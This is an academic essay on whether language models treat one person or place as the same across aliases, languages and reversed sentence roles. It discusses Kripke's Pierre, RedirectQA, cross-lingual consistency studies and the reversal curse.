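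On one view, a representation refers to whatever best fits the information attached to it, so two vectors co-refer if the same thing is the best fit for both. Kripke's objection to this view of names also applies to networks. Many people know nothing about the logician Gödel except that he proved a certain theorem. If another man had secretly proved it, they would still mean Gödel when they used his name, and would be wrong about him. Language models pick up a lot of false information, especially about obscure people. On the best-fit view, enough of it would change whom a vector stands for, so an answer that looked like a mistake about one person would be a correct answer about someone else.

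Probing suggests a simpler theory, that a state represents whatever it reliably occurs with. On this theory, a state that occurs whenever a text mentions Twain, under either name, represents Twain. Herrmann and Levinstein discuss three conditions from Harding: a representation must carry information about a property, the model must use that information, and it must be possible for the representation to be wrong. The simpler theory doesn't allow for the third, because a state that means whatever sets it off can never be wrong. If mentions of Twain normally set off a state, and mentions of one of his contemporaries set it off by mistake, the state would mean "one or other of these men".

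Some philosophers answer that a state is about what it has the function of tracking. A network's states would get their functions from training, so two vectors would co-refer if training shaped both of them because they helped the network track one thing. Training rewarded the model for predicting words, so one could argue that the vectors track two different strings and have no common referent. One could also argue that predicting what people write about Twain requires tracking the man. Herrmann and Levinstein's point about evolution supports the second argument, because the aim of training needn't limit what the trained system represents, but it doesn't show that any particular vector tracks Twain.

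Chalmers describes another approach, which David Lewis called radical interpretation. The interpreter starts with all the physical facts about a system and looks for the beliefs, desires and meanings that best make sense of it. Two vectors co-refer if the best overall interpretation gives them the same referent. The interpreter is supposed to be charitable and avoid attributing needless errors. If a model outputs opposite claims about "Twain" and "Clemens", charity is some reason to interpret the names as referring to two people. An interpreter who treats them as one person has to explain the conflict another way, for instance by supposing that the model lacks the belief that Twain is Clemens.

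Most of these theories will agree about ordinary names, because human usage fixes whom "Mark Twain" refers to and the model learned the name from that usage. They are more likely to disagree about states that have no word of their own, such as the prior-entity slot in Bogdan and Lindsey's model. A causal theorist can say that the vector at Bob's sentence is about Alice, since attention copied the information from Alice's sentence, although Alice is an invented character, which is a further problem for causal theories. A conceptual-role theorist has weaker grounds for saying the vector is about Alice, because the model uses it to work out who came after Alice but not which character is tall.

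## One person or place under two names

The French DJ David Guetta also works under the pseudonym Jack Back. When researchers prompted Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion weights, for his occupation under each name, it output "DJ" for David Guetta and "actor" for Jack Back.

Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) report this example in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*. It comes from RedirectQA, a collection they built of thousands of such question pairs. They wanted to know whether a model that has memorized a fact about someone can produce it whichever name the question uses. Earlier tests typically used only one name for each person or thing, so they couldn't show this.

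### Keeping the fact and changing the name

The facts in RedirectQA come from Wikidata, a public database that records each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "David Guetta, occupation, DJ". The names come from Wikipedia, where a redirect page sends anyone who looks up "NYT" to the article "The New York Times". Editors label many redirect pages by type, such as initialism, birth name, pseudonym or misspelling. Nishida and colleagues used the article's title as the canonical name and the redirect's title as the alternative one.

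Some redirects don't name the subject of the article they lead to. For instance, a book's title may redirect to the article on its author. The researchers therefore hand-picked 33 labels that clearly mark different ways of naming one thing. They also dropped any alternative name that matched the main English name of something else in Wikidata.

This left 14,672 facts and 15,888 pairs of a canonical and an alternative name. Within a pair, only the name in the question changes, and the correct answer stays the same. In 8,667 pairs the second name is an alternative name or abbreviation. In 4,928 it is a spelling variant, such as "J M Coetzee" without the full stops, and in 2,884 it is a common error, such as "Christian Ronaldo" for Cristiano Ronaldo. A few names fall into more than one group.

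Nishida and colleagues tested 13 models on the questions. Ten had publicly documented training text, two had downloadable weights, and one was the commercial model GPT-4o-mini. All 13 are small or old by the standards of late 2026, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of today's leading systems.

In every class of model, changing the name sometimes changed whether the answer was right. Spelling variants had the smallest effect, and alternative names and abbreviations had the largest, with common errors generally in between. Initialisms were especially hard. Longer versions of a name were easier, perhaps because they share clues with the canonical name. Larger models were often more consistent than smaller ones in the same family, but not always. The pattern was much the same with reworded questions.

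Asking about the canonical name did not always produce the better answer. Pythia-12B gave baseball as José García Castro's sport, but correctly gave soccer when asked about "Pepillo II", another name for him. Wikipedia's editors choose titles that suit human readers, and a model may have learned more about someone under a different name.

A preliminary test with Pythia-12B gives a better idea of how often this happens. The researchers added alternative names to PopQA, an existing set of factual questions, and compared 14,489 pairs.

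| | Right under canonical name | Wrong under canonical name |
|---|---|---|
| Right under alternative name | 4,285 | 608 |
| Wrong under alternative name | 2,821 | 6,775 |

In 23.7 per cent of pairs, the model was right under one name and wrong under the other. When it was right under the canonical name, it was wrong under the alternative name about 40 per cent of the time. It failed only under the alternative name more than four times as often as it failed only under the canonical name. Random variation alone should produce both kinds of failure about equally often, so the alternative name seems to make recall harder.

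### How often a name appears and how often its bearer does

Language models answer more accurately about things that their training text mentions often. This could be because they have often seen the name used in the question, or because they have often read about the same person or thing under any name. Suppose two aliases each appear 100 times in the training text. One belongs to a celebrity whom the text mentions 100,000 times in total, and the other to someone it mentions 200 times. A model that memorized facts separately for each name should answer questions that use either alias about equally well. A model that could draw on everything it had learned about a person, whichever name the question used, should do much better on the celebrity.

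To compare these possibilities, Nishida and colleagues ran the training text through a program that links mentions of people and things to Wikipedia articles. For each name in RedirectQA, they counted how often the text mentioned that person or thing under any name and how often it used that particular name. They kept only names the program found at least once, which left 4,284 pairs of a fact and a name for Pythia.

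The two counts tend to rise together because the names of famous people appear often. The researchers therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure how accuracy varies with one count after removing what the other predicts. For Pythia-12B and alternative names, the partial correlation was 0.146 for the bearer's frequency and 0.064 for the name's, both reliably above zero. For canonical names, the figures were 0.148 and −0.009, so the name's frequency added almost nothing once the bearer's frequency was known.

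Researchers have concluded that a model's recall of facts about a person depends partly on the name used. On this account, text about "David Guetta" helps a model answer questions about him under his alias, Jack Back, but less than it helps with questions that call him David Guetta.

The evidence for this is weak in places. The unadjusted correlation between the bearer's frequency and Pythia-12B's accuracy was only 0.218, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in accuracy. In the largest OLMo 2 model, the name's frequency mattered more than the bearer's for alternative names (0.114 against 0.065). The linking program also makes mistakes. If it missed many uses of obscure aliases, the bearer's frequency might predict accuracy partly because the alias counts were unreliable.

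In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) ran about 160,000 sentences through five models and measured how well the activations for different mentions of one entity clustered apart from those for other entities. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation, the models scored between 0.66 and 0.8 when the mentions used different names for the entity. Scores fell when the names shared few letters. For Saski Baskonia, a basketball team also known as Taugrés, Llama-2 7B scored 0.5.

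Sakata and colleagues then chose 20 organizations that each had several similar names and 20 whose names were dissimilar, and had Llama-2 7B complete sentences about their founding and headquarters. On average, the most common answer made up 71 per cent of an organization's completions when its names were similar and 39 per cent when they were dissimilar. They take this as evidence that muddled representations cause inconsistent answers. But the samples were small, and organizations with several dissimilar names may also be more obscure. The clusters came from names in full sentences, where the surrounding words can show which team is meant, so they don't establish that "Taugrés" alone would activate what the model has stored about Saski Baskonia.

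### When a different answer is a different belief

RedirectQA counts a pair of answers as consistent if both are right or both are wrong. In the preliminary test, both answers were wrong in 61 per cent of the consistent pairs. If a model called David Guetta a painter and his alias Jack Back a plumber, the pair would count as consistent even though the answers differ. Sakata and colleagues avoid this problem by counting matching answers whether or not they are right.

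A pair that counts as inconsistent may not involve two beliefs either. Each prompt in RedirectQA contains 15 solved examples before the question, which strongly encourages the model to give some answer. If Pythia had learned nothing about Jack Back, "actor" would be a reasonable guess. Someone who guesses an occupation because an examiner insists on one doesn't necessarily believe it. A guess can also be right by luck, perhaps because "Pepillo II" sounds like a footballer's nickname.

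"Jack Back" is also one letter short of "Jack Black", the name of a well-known actor. Models often interpret misspellings correctly, so Pythia may have taken the name to mean the actor. Its answer would then have been true of him and consistent with everything it believed about Guetta.

Alternatively, Pythia may have stored both Guetta's occupation and his pseudonym but failed to use them. The wording of a question can cause this kind of failure even when the fact stays the same. Semenov and Sennrich (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, compared questions made by inserting names into fixed templates, which were often ungrammatical, with questions that Google Translate had translated as whole sentences. In Czech, Llama-2-7B ranked the correct answer first for 57.9 per cent of facts with the templates and 67.0 per cent with the full translations.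 An unfamiliar name might similarly prevent a model from using information it has stored.

Further questions would help separate these possibilities. A researcher could ask Pythia for the occupations of people with invented names. If "actor" is just as likely for them, Pythia was probably guessing about Jack Back. If Pythia gives "actor" for Jack Back in many wordings but not for invented names, its answer draws on some information, though perhaps about Jack Black. If it agrees that Jack Back is a DJ but rejects the same claim about other names, it had trouble recalling the fact, much as Lucille did with the name "Gretl".

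### Whether the model accepts that the names share a bearer

If Pythia represents Jack Back and David Guetta as two people, it can coherently give them different occupations. In an appendix, Nishida and colleagues tested whether Pythia-12B treats the two names in a pair as names for the same thing. They asked questions such as "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" and included false pairs, half made by changing one random character in a name and half by substituting a similar entity.

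Pythia accepted 33.4 per cent of the true pairs and rejected 71.1 per cent of the false ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of these two rates, was 52.2 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. It accepted only 30.5 per cent of true pairs that involved a spelling variant, although models' factual answers were most consistent on those pairs. A model can apparently give consistent factual answers across two spellings of a name without accepting, when asked, that both refer to the same person or place.

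Some of these failures may come from the test. Its wording depended on the kind of name, so a model that answered "no" might have been rejecting the description "initialism" and not the identity. The test also made false pairs by changing one random character in a name, which produces something very like a misspelling. For example, "Stan Covaleski" and the baseball player Stan Coveleski count as a true pair, but another one-letter change to his name would count as a false pair.

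The study's main analysis also doesn't match the answers in this test with the answers to the factual questions. We therefore don't know whether Pythia's factual answers differed mostly for names it classified as belonging to different people, or whether it would classify Jack Back and David Guetta as the same person.

Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*, tested in more detail whether models accept that two names belong to one person. They used 601 pairs of names from Wikidata, each linking a person's main name to an alias, birth name, pseudonym or nickname. For almost every true pair they made a false one from the names of two people in the same occupation. Results differed widely across the five models. With English questions and names in Latin letters, Qwen2.5-7B accepted 56.3 per cent of the true pairs and rejected 99.6 per cent of the false ones. Gemma-2-2b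 accepted 98.1 per cent of the true pairs but rejected only 41.5 per cent of the false ones. Sarvam-M, a 24-billion-parameter model adapted to Indian languages, did well on both, accepting 87.6 per cent of the true pairs and rejecting 97.2 per cent of the false ones.

A model that rejects most true pairs may still be able to tell them from false ones. When the questions were in Marathi and the names in Devanagari, the script used for Marathi and Hindi, Qwen accepted just 8.5 per cent of the true pairs. Gopal and colleagues also measured how strongly it favoured "yes" over "no" for each pair. On pairs they had held back for testing, a true pair scored higher than a false one about 95 per cent of the time. Adding a constant to every score, which lowers the threshold for a "yes", raised balanced accuracy from 52.5 to 87.9 per cent. Qwen mostly ranked the pairs correctly, but its threshold was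 too high.

The ranking of some pairs may reflect how similar the two names looked. A simple classifier that compared only their spelling scored 93.3 per cent. When the researchers rebuilt the false pairs so that more of the names resembled each other, the classifier fell to 79.6 per cent, while a probe of Qwen's activations scored 90.8 per cent. So the activations contained information that the classifier could not get from spelling, though this might include how familiar the names were.

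In another experiment, Gopal and colleagues added the same vector to Qwen's activations at the second name in every pair. Acceptance of true pairs in Marathi rose from 6.5 to 33.5 per cent, and Qwen still rejected 98.5 per cent of false pairs. The vector couldn't have supplied information about any particular person. It seems mainly to have made Qwen more likely to say yes, so Qwen's earlier "no" answers to true pairs weren't good evidence that it took the names to belong to two people.

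### Applying the coherence bound to David Guetta

Applying the coherence bound requires a model's credences, which cannot be inferred from whether an answer is right or wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has credence 0.95 that David Guetta is a DJ and 0.25 that Jack Back is. These credences differ by 0.70, which is coherent only if the model's credence that Guetta and Back are the same man is 0.3 or less.

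Different answers can also come from almost identical credences. A model might give "DJ" a credence of 0.41 and "actor" 0.40 for Guetta, and the reverse for Jack Back. It would then answer "DJ" to one question and "actor" to the other. But its credences for each occupation would differ by only 0.01 between the two names, which is coherent even if its credence that the names belong to one man is 0.98. A model could also answer "DJ" both times with credences of 0.95 and 0.45. RedirectQA would count those answers as consistent, but the credences would be incoherent if the model's credence that the names belong to one man were 0.90.

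The probabilities of the model's next word don't directly measure these credences. "DJ" competes with "musician" and "record producer", which are also true of Guetta, so it can get a low probability even if the model's credence that he is a DJ is high. Asking whether each man is a DJ would be better, but some models answer "yes" too often and others hardly ever, as Gemma and Qwen did with identities. A researcher would first have to check, on other questions, how often "yes" is correct when the model gives it a certain probability.

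She should ask about each name in a separate conversation, then ask about both in a single conversation, including whether they belong to the same man. Mentioning Guetta may help the model recall what it knows about Jack Back. If the difference then disappears, the problem was probably one of recall. If it remains while the model is confident that the two names belong to one man, the model's credences are incoherent. She could also edit what the model has stored about Guetta and then ask about Jack Back, since such edits can fail to carry over to an alias.

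Most of the changed answers in the preliminary test probably do not reflect contrary beliefs. They usually went from right under the canonical name to wrong under the alternative one, as we would expect if the model often failed to recall the fact when given the alternative name. A wrong answer would count as a contrary belief only if it were stable and based on information about the person named.

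### Understanding that other people's beliefs depend on names

People who have read the comics understand that Lois Lane's beliefs about Superman depend on whether she hears him called "Superman" or "Clark Kent", but their own beliefs about him don't depend on the name. Philosophers call a context like "Lois believes that…" referentially opaque because replacing an expression in it with another for the same thing can make a true sentence false.

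"She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" may be true while "She wants to meet the first person in space" is false, since she may not know that they are the same person. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos", however, must both be true or both be false. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022) tested whether two early language models, GPT-2-XL and BERT-large, represented this difference. They used pairs of a name and a description, such as "Yuri Gagarin" and "the first person in space", and kept only the pairs that the model could match.

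A probe trained on the models' activations distinguished the two kinds of sentence pair perfectly, but it could have done so just by detecting verbs such as "wants". The researchers therefore joined the sentences, as in "He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin", and changed the expression in only one half. The probe now had to detect which half had changed, and its accuracy fell to 50.4 per cent for GPT-2 and 51.0 per cent for BERT, about the same as guessing. With GPT-2, it identified only 15.5 per cent of the pairs that differed in meaning.

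The models might still have encoded the difference in a form that this probe couldn't detect. Wu and colleagues also report that further training with labelled examples could teach models the distinction. They avoided pairs of proper names, partly because these are harder to analyse in theory. Referentialists and Fregeans, for example, would mark different answers as correct.

GPT-2 and BERT are now mainly of historical interest. Steele and colleagues found that more recent models can keep track of what a character believes separately from what is true in the story. Working out what Lois believes requires that ability, but their experiment concerned values such as colours, not two names for one person. A more direct test would be to tell a model that Clark Kent is Superman and that Lois doesn't know it, then ask whether she thinks her colleague can fly. A model could answer correctly and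 still not know what Jack Back does for a living, because it hasn't connected that name with the person's other name.

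## One fact asked about in two languages

Multilingual language models often get a fact right in one language and wrong in another. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) introduces this fault with an example from LLaMA2. When researchers asked the model in Chinese for the capital of Canada, it answered "Toronto", even though the activations partway through its layers had favoured the English word "Ottawa".

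A model that answers the same question differently in two languages resembles Kripke's Pierre, who thought that Londres was pretty and that London was not. Pierre was coherent because he didn't know that the two names stood for one city. But a multilingual model can usually translate the names in the question, so this defense may not apply to it.

### Languages as Fregean senses

Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *Separating form and meaning*, treated a question and its translation as two Fregean senses of one meaning, and tested whether ChatGPT answered both the same way. ChatGPT wrote the translations itself, so if its answers differed, it was inconsistent across two questions that it had presented as equivalent.

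The study tested ChatGPT in English, German and Chinese on two tasks: deciding whether two sentences meant the same, and deciding whether one sentence entailed another, contradicted it or did neither. Its answers to the original and the translation matched in 63 to 86 per cent of cases, depending on the task and languages. When it answered the English questions twice, 98 or 99 per cent of its answers matched, so random variation explains little of the disagreement. Poor translation doesn't seem to explain much either, since translation quality barely predicted whether the answers would match.

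In a larger study, *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024), the same researchers tested a later version of GPT-3.5 on English paraphrases and on translations into German, Italian, Dutch and Swedish. They included simple factual questions, such as who won a given Olympic medal. On medals in downhill skiing, the model gave matching answers to a question and its English paraphrase 61.5 per cent of the time, compared with 88.9 per cent when given the same wording twice. It got most of these questions wrong, so many of its answers were probably guesses, but they still depended on the wording.

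Ohmer and colleagues acknowledge that calling translations different senses stretches Frege's term. Frege allowed two expressions to share a sense, and a good translation arguably keeps the sense of the original. The study's factual questions also differ from Pierre's case. When the researchers asked for a writer's year of birth, they translated the rest of the sentence but not the name. A model that answered differently in Dutch and English couldn't have been misled by a second name for the writer, although it might in principle have had two representations under one name, as Peter did with "Paderewski".

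Accuracy still depended on the language of the question. GPT-3.5 was almost 4 percentage points more accurate about Dutch writers when asked in Dutch than on average across the five languages. Most of the other languages showed a similar advantage for their own writers and companies. We would expect this if the model had learned some facts from Dutch text and couldn't fully use them in other languages.

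Ohmer and colleagues point out that a model can learn the right answer separately in each language, but is less likely to make the same mistake twice by coincidence. If a model wrongly names Marrakesh as the capital of Morocco in both English and German, that is therefore better evidence of a single representation than if it correctly names Rabat in both. In the 2023 study, ChatGPT judged whether two English sentences meant the same, then answered the same question in its own German translation. Its answers matched 89 per cent of the time when the English answer was correct and 67 per cent when it was wrong.

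### Newer measurements

The problem has persisted in models newer than GPT-3.5. In *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open models with up to 13 billion weights on 2,619 facts in 17 languages. They compared each model's answers for every pair of languages and asked it to translate the names involved, such as "France" and "Paris".

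They counted a fact as consistent only if the model got it right in both languages. The rest therefore include facts that it got wrong in both, which are no evidence of conflict if the two wrong answers agree. Combining these results with each model's average accuracy in a single language gives a rough breakdown:

| Model | Right in both | Right in one only | Wrong in both | At least one name translated |
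|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B | 64% | 18% | 18% | over 99% |
| LLaMA 8B | 60% | 22% | 18% | over 99% |
| Qwen 8B | 52% | 26% | 22% | 98% |
| OLMo 13B | 24% | 38% | 38% | 88% |

OLMo learned mainly from English text, which probably explains its low scores. The other three models answered correctly in one language and incorrectly in the other in roughly a fifth to a quarter of the comparisons, although they could nearly always translate either the subject or the answer in at least one direction. The last column counts that as translating the fact, which is a lenient standard because a model that could translate "Paris" but not "France" would pass.

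*Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) examines newer models, including Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-20b, and describes their factual answers across languages as "systematically unstable". The researchers sampled each model's answers repeatedly, with varied wordings, and compared how often each answer appeared in different languages. Repeated sampling gives a better idea of a model's credences than one answer per language.

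Researchers also disagree about what should count toward a consistency score. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) takes only the claims a model judges correctly in English and measures how many it still judges correctly in another language, so making the same mistake in both languages does not raise the score. That makes sense for a fact-checker, but someone investigating whether a model has one belief or two should count shared mistakes, for the reason Ohmer and colleagues give. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) notes that a perfectly accurate model is automatically consistent, so a new training method may raise consistency merely by making the model more accurate. The paper therefore compares methods while holding fixed whether both answers, one or neither was right.

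### Where the languages meet and part

Wang and colleagues traced how LLaMA2-7B and a smaller model, BLOOM-560M, arrived at their answers. They used the logit lens, which turns a middle layer's activations into a ranking of possible next words, as if that layer were the last. In LLaMA2, the correct answer started to climb the ranking around layer 12, both in English and in the language of the question. Around layer 28, the English answer began to fall while the one in the question's language kept rising.

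The activations followed a similar course. For the same question in English and another language, they became more alike towards the middle layers and less alike at the end. Some of this similarity might have come from the kind of question, so the researchers also compared questions about the capitals of different countries and questions about unrelated matters. Around layer 9 of LLaMA2, the activations for questions about capitals began to differ from those for questions about, say, official languages. From layer 12, the activations for Canada's capital also differed from those for Spain's. The same question in two languages did not produce clearly different activations until around layer 28. LLaMA2 therefore seems to identify the kind of fact being asked about, then find the answer, then put it into the right language.

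The middle layers of LLaMA2 favour English words, perhaps because nearly 90 per cent of its training text was English. BLOOM's training text was about 31 per cent English, and its middle layers favour a mixture of European languages. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) reviews a study that used cross-layer transcoders, which break a network's computation into simpler features and trace them across several layers. The study also found language-specific processing at the beginning and end, with shared representations in between, even in models whose training text was not mostly English. The review concludes that sharing is a fundamental property of the architecture. This goes further than the evidence it describes, since models might also learn to share representations because people write about the same world in every language.

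A model can lose a fact learned in one language at two stages when asked about it in another. When LLaMA2 answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language, Wang and colleagues usually found the right answer ranked near the top in the middle layers. A wrong answer then overtook it in the final layers, as when "Toronto" overtook the correct answer, "Ottawa".

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, found that failures often begin earlier. They tested Llama-3.2-3B in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. In 78.3 per cent of its errors, the correct English answer never reached the top of the ranking. In the remaining 21.7 per cent, it did so before the model gave a wrong answer in the other language. The two studies are compatible, because Wang and colleagues selected facts that their model could recall in English, while Lu and colleagues counted all errors,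 which may include errors on facts their model had never learned.

Some of the earlier failures probably occurred because questions in other languages didn't trigger the process that recalls facts in English strongly enough. Given "The official religion in Thailand is", a model has to identify that the answer should be a religion before it can produce "Buddhism". At layer 16, the word for the kind of fact ranked first for 43 per cent of English prompts, but for only 33 per cent of prompts in other languages.

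### Helping a model use what it has stored

Llama-3.2-3B was better at translating the answers than at recalling them. It produced the right word 56.1 per cent of the time when Lu and colleagues gave it the English answer to translate, but only 21.3 per cent when they asked the factual question. Both tasks relied on layers 22 to 27, but neuron activity there was only partly similar.

The researchers averaged the model's activations over many translation prompts, subtracted the average over factual questions, and added the resulting vector to the activations during factual questions. When the model had already found the correct English answer, it now translated that answer into the right language 67.74 per cent of the time, up from 39.56 per cent. A second vector, taken from prompts that included five solved examples, strengthened the earlier recall stage. Adding both vectors raised accuracy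 by an average of about 19 percentage points. The same vectors worked across languages and kinds of fact, so they can't have supplied the answers.

Wang and colleagues tried skipping the last layers instead. They used questions that each model had answered correctly to fit a linear formula that converted activations from a late layer directly into final ones. Accuracy rose from 71.47 to 76.08 per cent in LLaMA2 and from 43.24 to 51.67 per cent in BLOOM. The right answer could therefore still be recovered in at least some cases where the original final layers had lost it.

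Training can also change how much a model shares between languages. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods on 60,000 facts in 12 languages. One method, which pooled rewards across languages, seemed to make the model's internal representations less specific to each language. Another produced the largest gains in consistency, but these did not carry over to answers the model wrote freely.

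### When the same question isn't the same question

The capital of Canada is Ottawa in any language, but Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* that some questions have different correct answers in different languages, even when translated accurately.

Their example is knowing how to do something. Mizumoto had earlier asked English and Japanese speakers about a person who had never skied but had studied textbooks and videos. Of the English speakers, 19 per cent said that this person knew how to ski, compared with 68 per cent of the Japanese speakers who answered the corresponding question. In another story, someone gained the ability to sing well artificially, without training. Here 79 per cent of the English speakers and 17 per cent of the Japanese speakers said that the person knew how.

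Mizumoto and colleagues think the expressions stand for different concepts. No known cultural difference would make Japanese speakers more generous in one story and stricter in the other. An earlier linguistic analysis also suggests that the Japanese expression is about how one ought to do something rather than whether one is able to. On that reading, the person with the textbooks could know how to ski in the Japanese sense but not in the English one. DeepL and ChatGPT nevertheless generally translated each expression into the other and back.

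If this is right, a bilingual person can answer "no" in English and "yes" in Japanese without contradiction. The coherence bound doesn't apply when the two questions are about different properties, even if the speaker is certain that they are about the same skier.

In 2024, Mizumoto and colleagues gave four chatbots these stories and two similar ones about swimming and riding a bicycle. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3 answered "no" almost every time in both languages. Microsoft's Copilot came closest to human speakers, answering "no" in English and "yes" in Japanese about skiing, and the reverse about singing. But it answered "no" in Japanese about swimming, although that story was meant to be an exact counterpart of the skiing one. Gemini's answers were more erratic, and on singing they were the opposite of most people's in both languages.

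ChatGPT's consistency isn't clearly a success here. If the concepts differ, its "no" about the singer is wrong in English by the standards of most speakers, and its "no" about the skier is wrong in Japanese. Copilot's answers fit the two concepts better, but when the researchers pointed out that they differed between the languages, it accepted that it had been inconsistent and corrected itself differently in different conversations. It may have learned how people use each expression without representing the difference between them.

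Another test would be to ask a chatbot in English whether the Japanese expression applies to the person with the textbooks. If it has two concepts, it should say that the Japanese expression applies and the English one doesn't, even within a single conversation. A model that called Toronto the capital of Canada in Chinese couldn't be defended in the same way, because the Chinese word for "capital" doesn't apply to Toronto either.

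### How far a model is like Pierre

Pierre got his two opinions from different sources. A multilingual model also learns partly different things from text in different languages, as GPT-3.5's advantage with Dutch writers suggests. But the Ottawa example is different, because LLaMA2 had the correct answer available while it was processing the Chinese question and lost it before it finished. Nothing in Kripke's story suggests that Pierre has "London is pretty" available in the same way when he says in English that it is not.

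The larger difference is that Pierre would deny that Londres is London, whereas a model may be almost certain that the English and Chinese questions about Canada's capital have the same answer. If its credence that they do is 0.99, then by the coherence bound its credence in Ottawa can differ by at most 0.01 between the languages. If that credence is 0.9 in English and 0.3 in Chinese, and both credences guide the model in the same circumstances, it is incoherent.

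A model that can translate a name may still not accept that the two names refer to the same thing. Liu and colleagues showed their models three examples of translated names before asking for another, and a model might complete such a list without using the connection for anything else. To see whether supplying the connection helped, they added the English name in brackets after the original-language name, roughly as if someone had asked Pierre about "London (Londres)". They took the facts that a model got right in at least one of two languages and measured the share it got right in both. This share rose from 78 to 83 per cent for Gemma 12B, so most of the disagreement remained. It rose from 39 to 55 per cent for OLMo 13B, which had been worse at translating names. Some of OLMo's errors may therefore have resembled Pierre's, though the English name might simply have been a better cue for recall.

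Pierre needed new information to resolve his conflict, whereas the vectors that improved Llama-3.2-3B's answers contained nothing specific to Thailand or any other subject of the questions. At least where the right English answer had already appeared, the model had the necessary information but did not use it.

One could reply that this is still a kind of excuse. A model may be able to translate "Ottawa" on request but not use that ability when it answers a question in Chinese. Lu and colleagues' finding about neurons supports this reply, since translating on request and converting an answer during recall used partly different patterns of activity. The model would then be less like Pierre than like David Lewis, who never combined his beliefs about the streets of Princeton.

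The reply explains the conflict, but it doesn't make the model rational in the way Pierre is. A model could translate the question into English, answer it and translate the answer back, which sometimes helps. In the 2023 study, ChatGPT's accuracy on German questions about entailment rose from 48 to 65 per cent when it first translated them into English. But when Wang and colleagues used Google Translate to put LLaMA2's questions into English and its answers back into the original language, accuracy fell from 71.47 to 53.88 per cent. A model that compares its answers in two languages may therefore detect a conflict without being able to determine which answer to keep.

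It is also unclear whether the answer "Toronto" expresses a belief. If LLaMA2 also placed the Canadian parliament in Toronto across many Chinese wordings, a separate body of belief would seem to guide its Chinese answers. If it correctly placed the parliament in Ottawa, "Toronto" would look more like a slip. As with aliases, the fairer test is to ask both questions in one conversation, have the model translate the names, and let it reason in writing before it answers. If the model accepts that the questions are the same but still confidently answers Ottawa in English and Toronto in Chinese, it has contradicted itself.

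## One entity as the subject and as the object of a sentence

A language model can fail to produce a fact even when the names and language stay the same. In 2023, GPT-4 correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but couldn't name Tom Cruise when researchers asked for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The two questions differ only in which person they mention and which one the model must supply.

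A model trained on "A is B" may be unable to answer who B is, a problem researchers call the reversal curse. The curse also affects other relations that have an inverse, such as "mother of" and "child of". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) adds that swapping A and B doesn't always produce a valid inverse. For example, Tom Cruise is an actor, but a model shouldn't answer "Tom Cruise" whenever someone asks who an actor is.

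### Facts learned in one direction

To control what a model had read, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, invented celebrities such as Daphne Barrington, director of "A Journey Through Time". They fine-tuned GPT-3 on these facts, which means that they trained it further on a small set of new texts. For 30 celebrities the name always came before the description, and for another 30 it came after. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, and the test questions used new ones. The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, gave these results:

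| Order in training | Correct when asked in the same order | Correct when asked in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50 per cent is partly due to strict scoring, since a description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. The zeros are more surprising, because when the question gave a description, the model assigned the right name no more probability than a random name from the same set. Training it on other celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders didn't help.

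Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. It named a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, which produced 1,573 parent-child pairs. When given the parent, it named the child at least once in ten attempts for only 33 per cent of those pairs. This is weaker evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 was trained on, and it may have been trained to avoid answering questions about private individuals. But earlier models without that kind of training were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

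Language models are usually trained to predict the next word, which explains part of this. Training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of…" makes a model better at producing the film after the name, but does not reward it for producing the name after the film. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested this explanation on GLM, a model that can also learn by filling in blanks from the words on both sides. After next-word training, both sizes of GLM scored 0 per cent on reversed questions. After blank-filling on the same facts, they scored 88 and 74 per cent.

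The effect persists in newer models that learn by next-word prediction. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that Gemma-3 4B scored near zero on reversed facts. That model is small by current standards, and this kind of experiment is weak evidence of how often the leading models fail on real facts. The leading models' training text states many facts in both orders, so they can learn each direction separately, but less popular facts may appear in only one order. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue that the problem therefore persists even with trillions of words of training text, since a few things account for most mentions and the rest appear rarely.

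### How one person can have two representations

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, propose a deeper explanation. The binding problem, an old question in neuroscience, is how a brain or network combines information from different places into a single piece of knowledge. Wang and Sun think language models do this badly when one entity switches between subject and object.

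Suppose a model is learning the sentence "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone". Its lower layers combine the tokens "Tom" and "Smith" into a representation of the man, and its middle layers use that representation to work out who his wife is. Its upper layers then represent Mary Stone and produce her name. If someone later asks for Mary Stone's husband, the lower layers have to build a representation of her from her name. But training has connected Tom in the lower layers with Mary in the upper ones, and next-word prediction doesn't require the two representations of Mary to have anything in common. The model therefore has trouble inferring that "Mary Stone's husband is Tom Smith" is the same fact with the roles exchanged.

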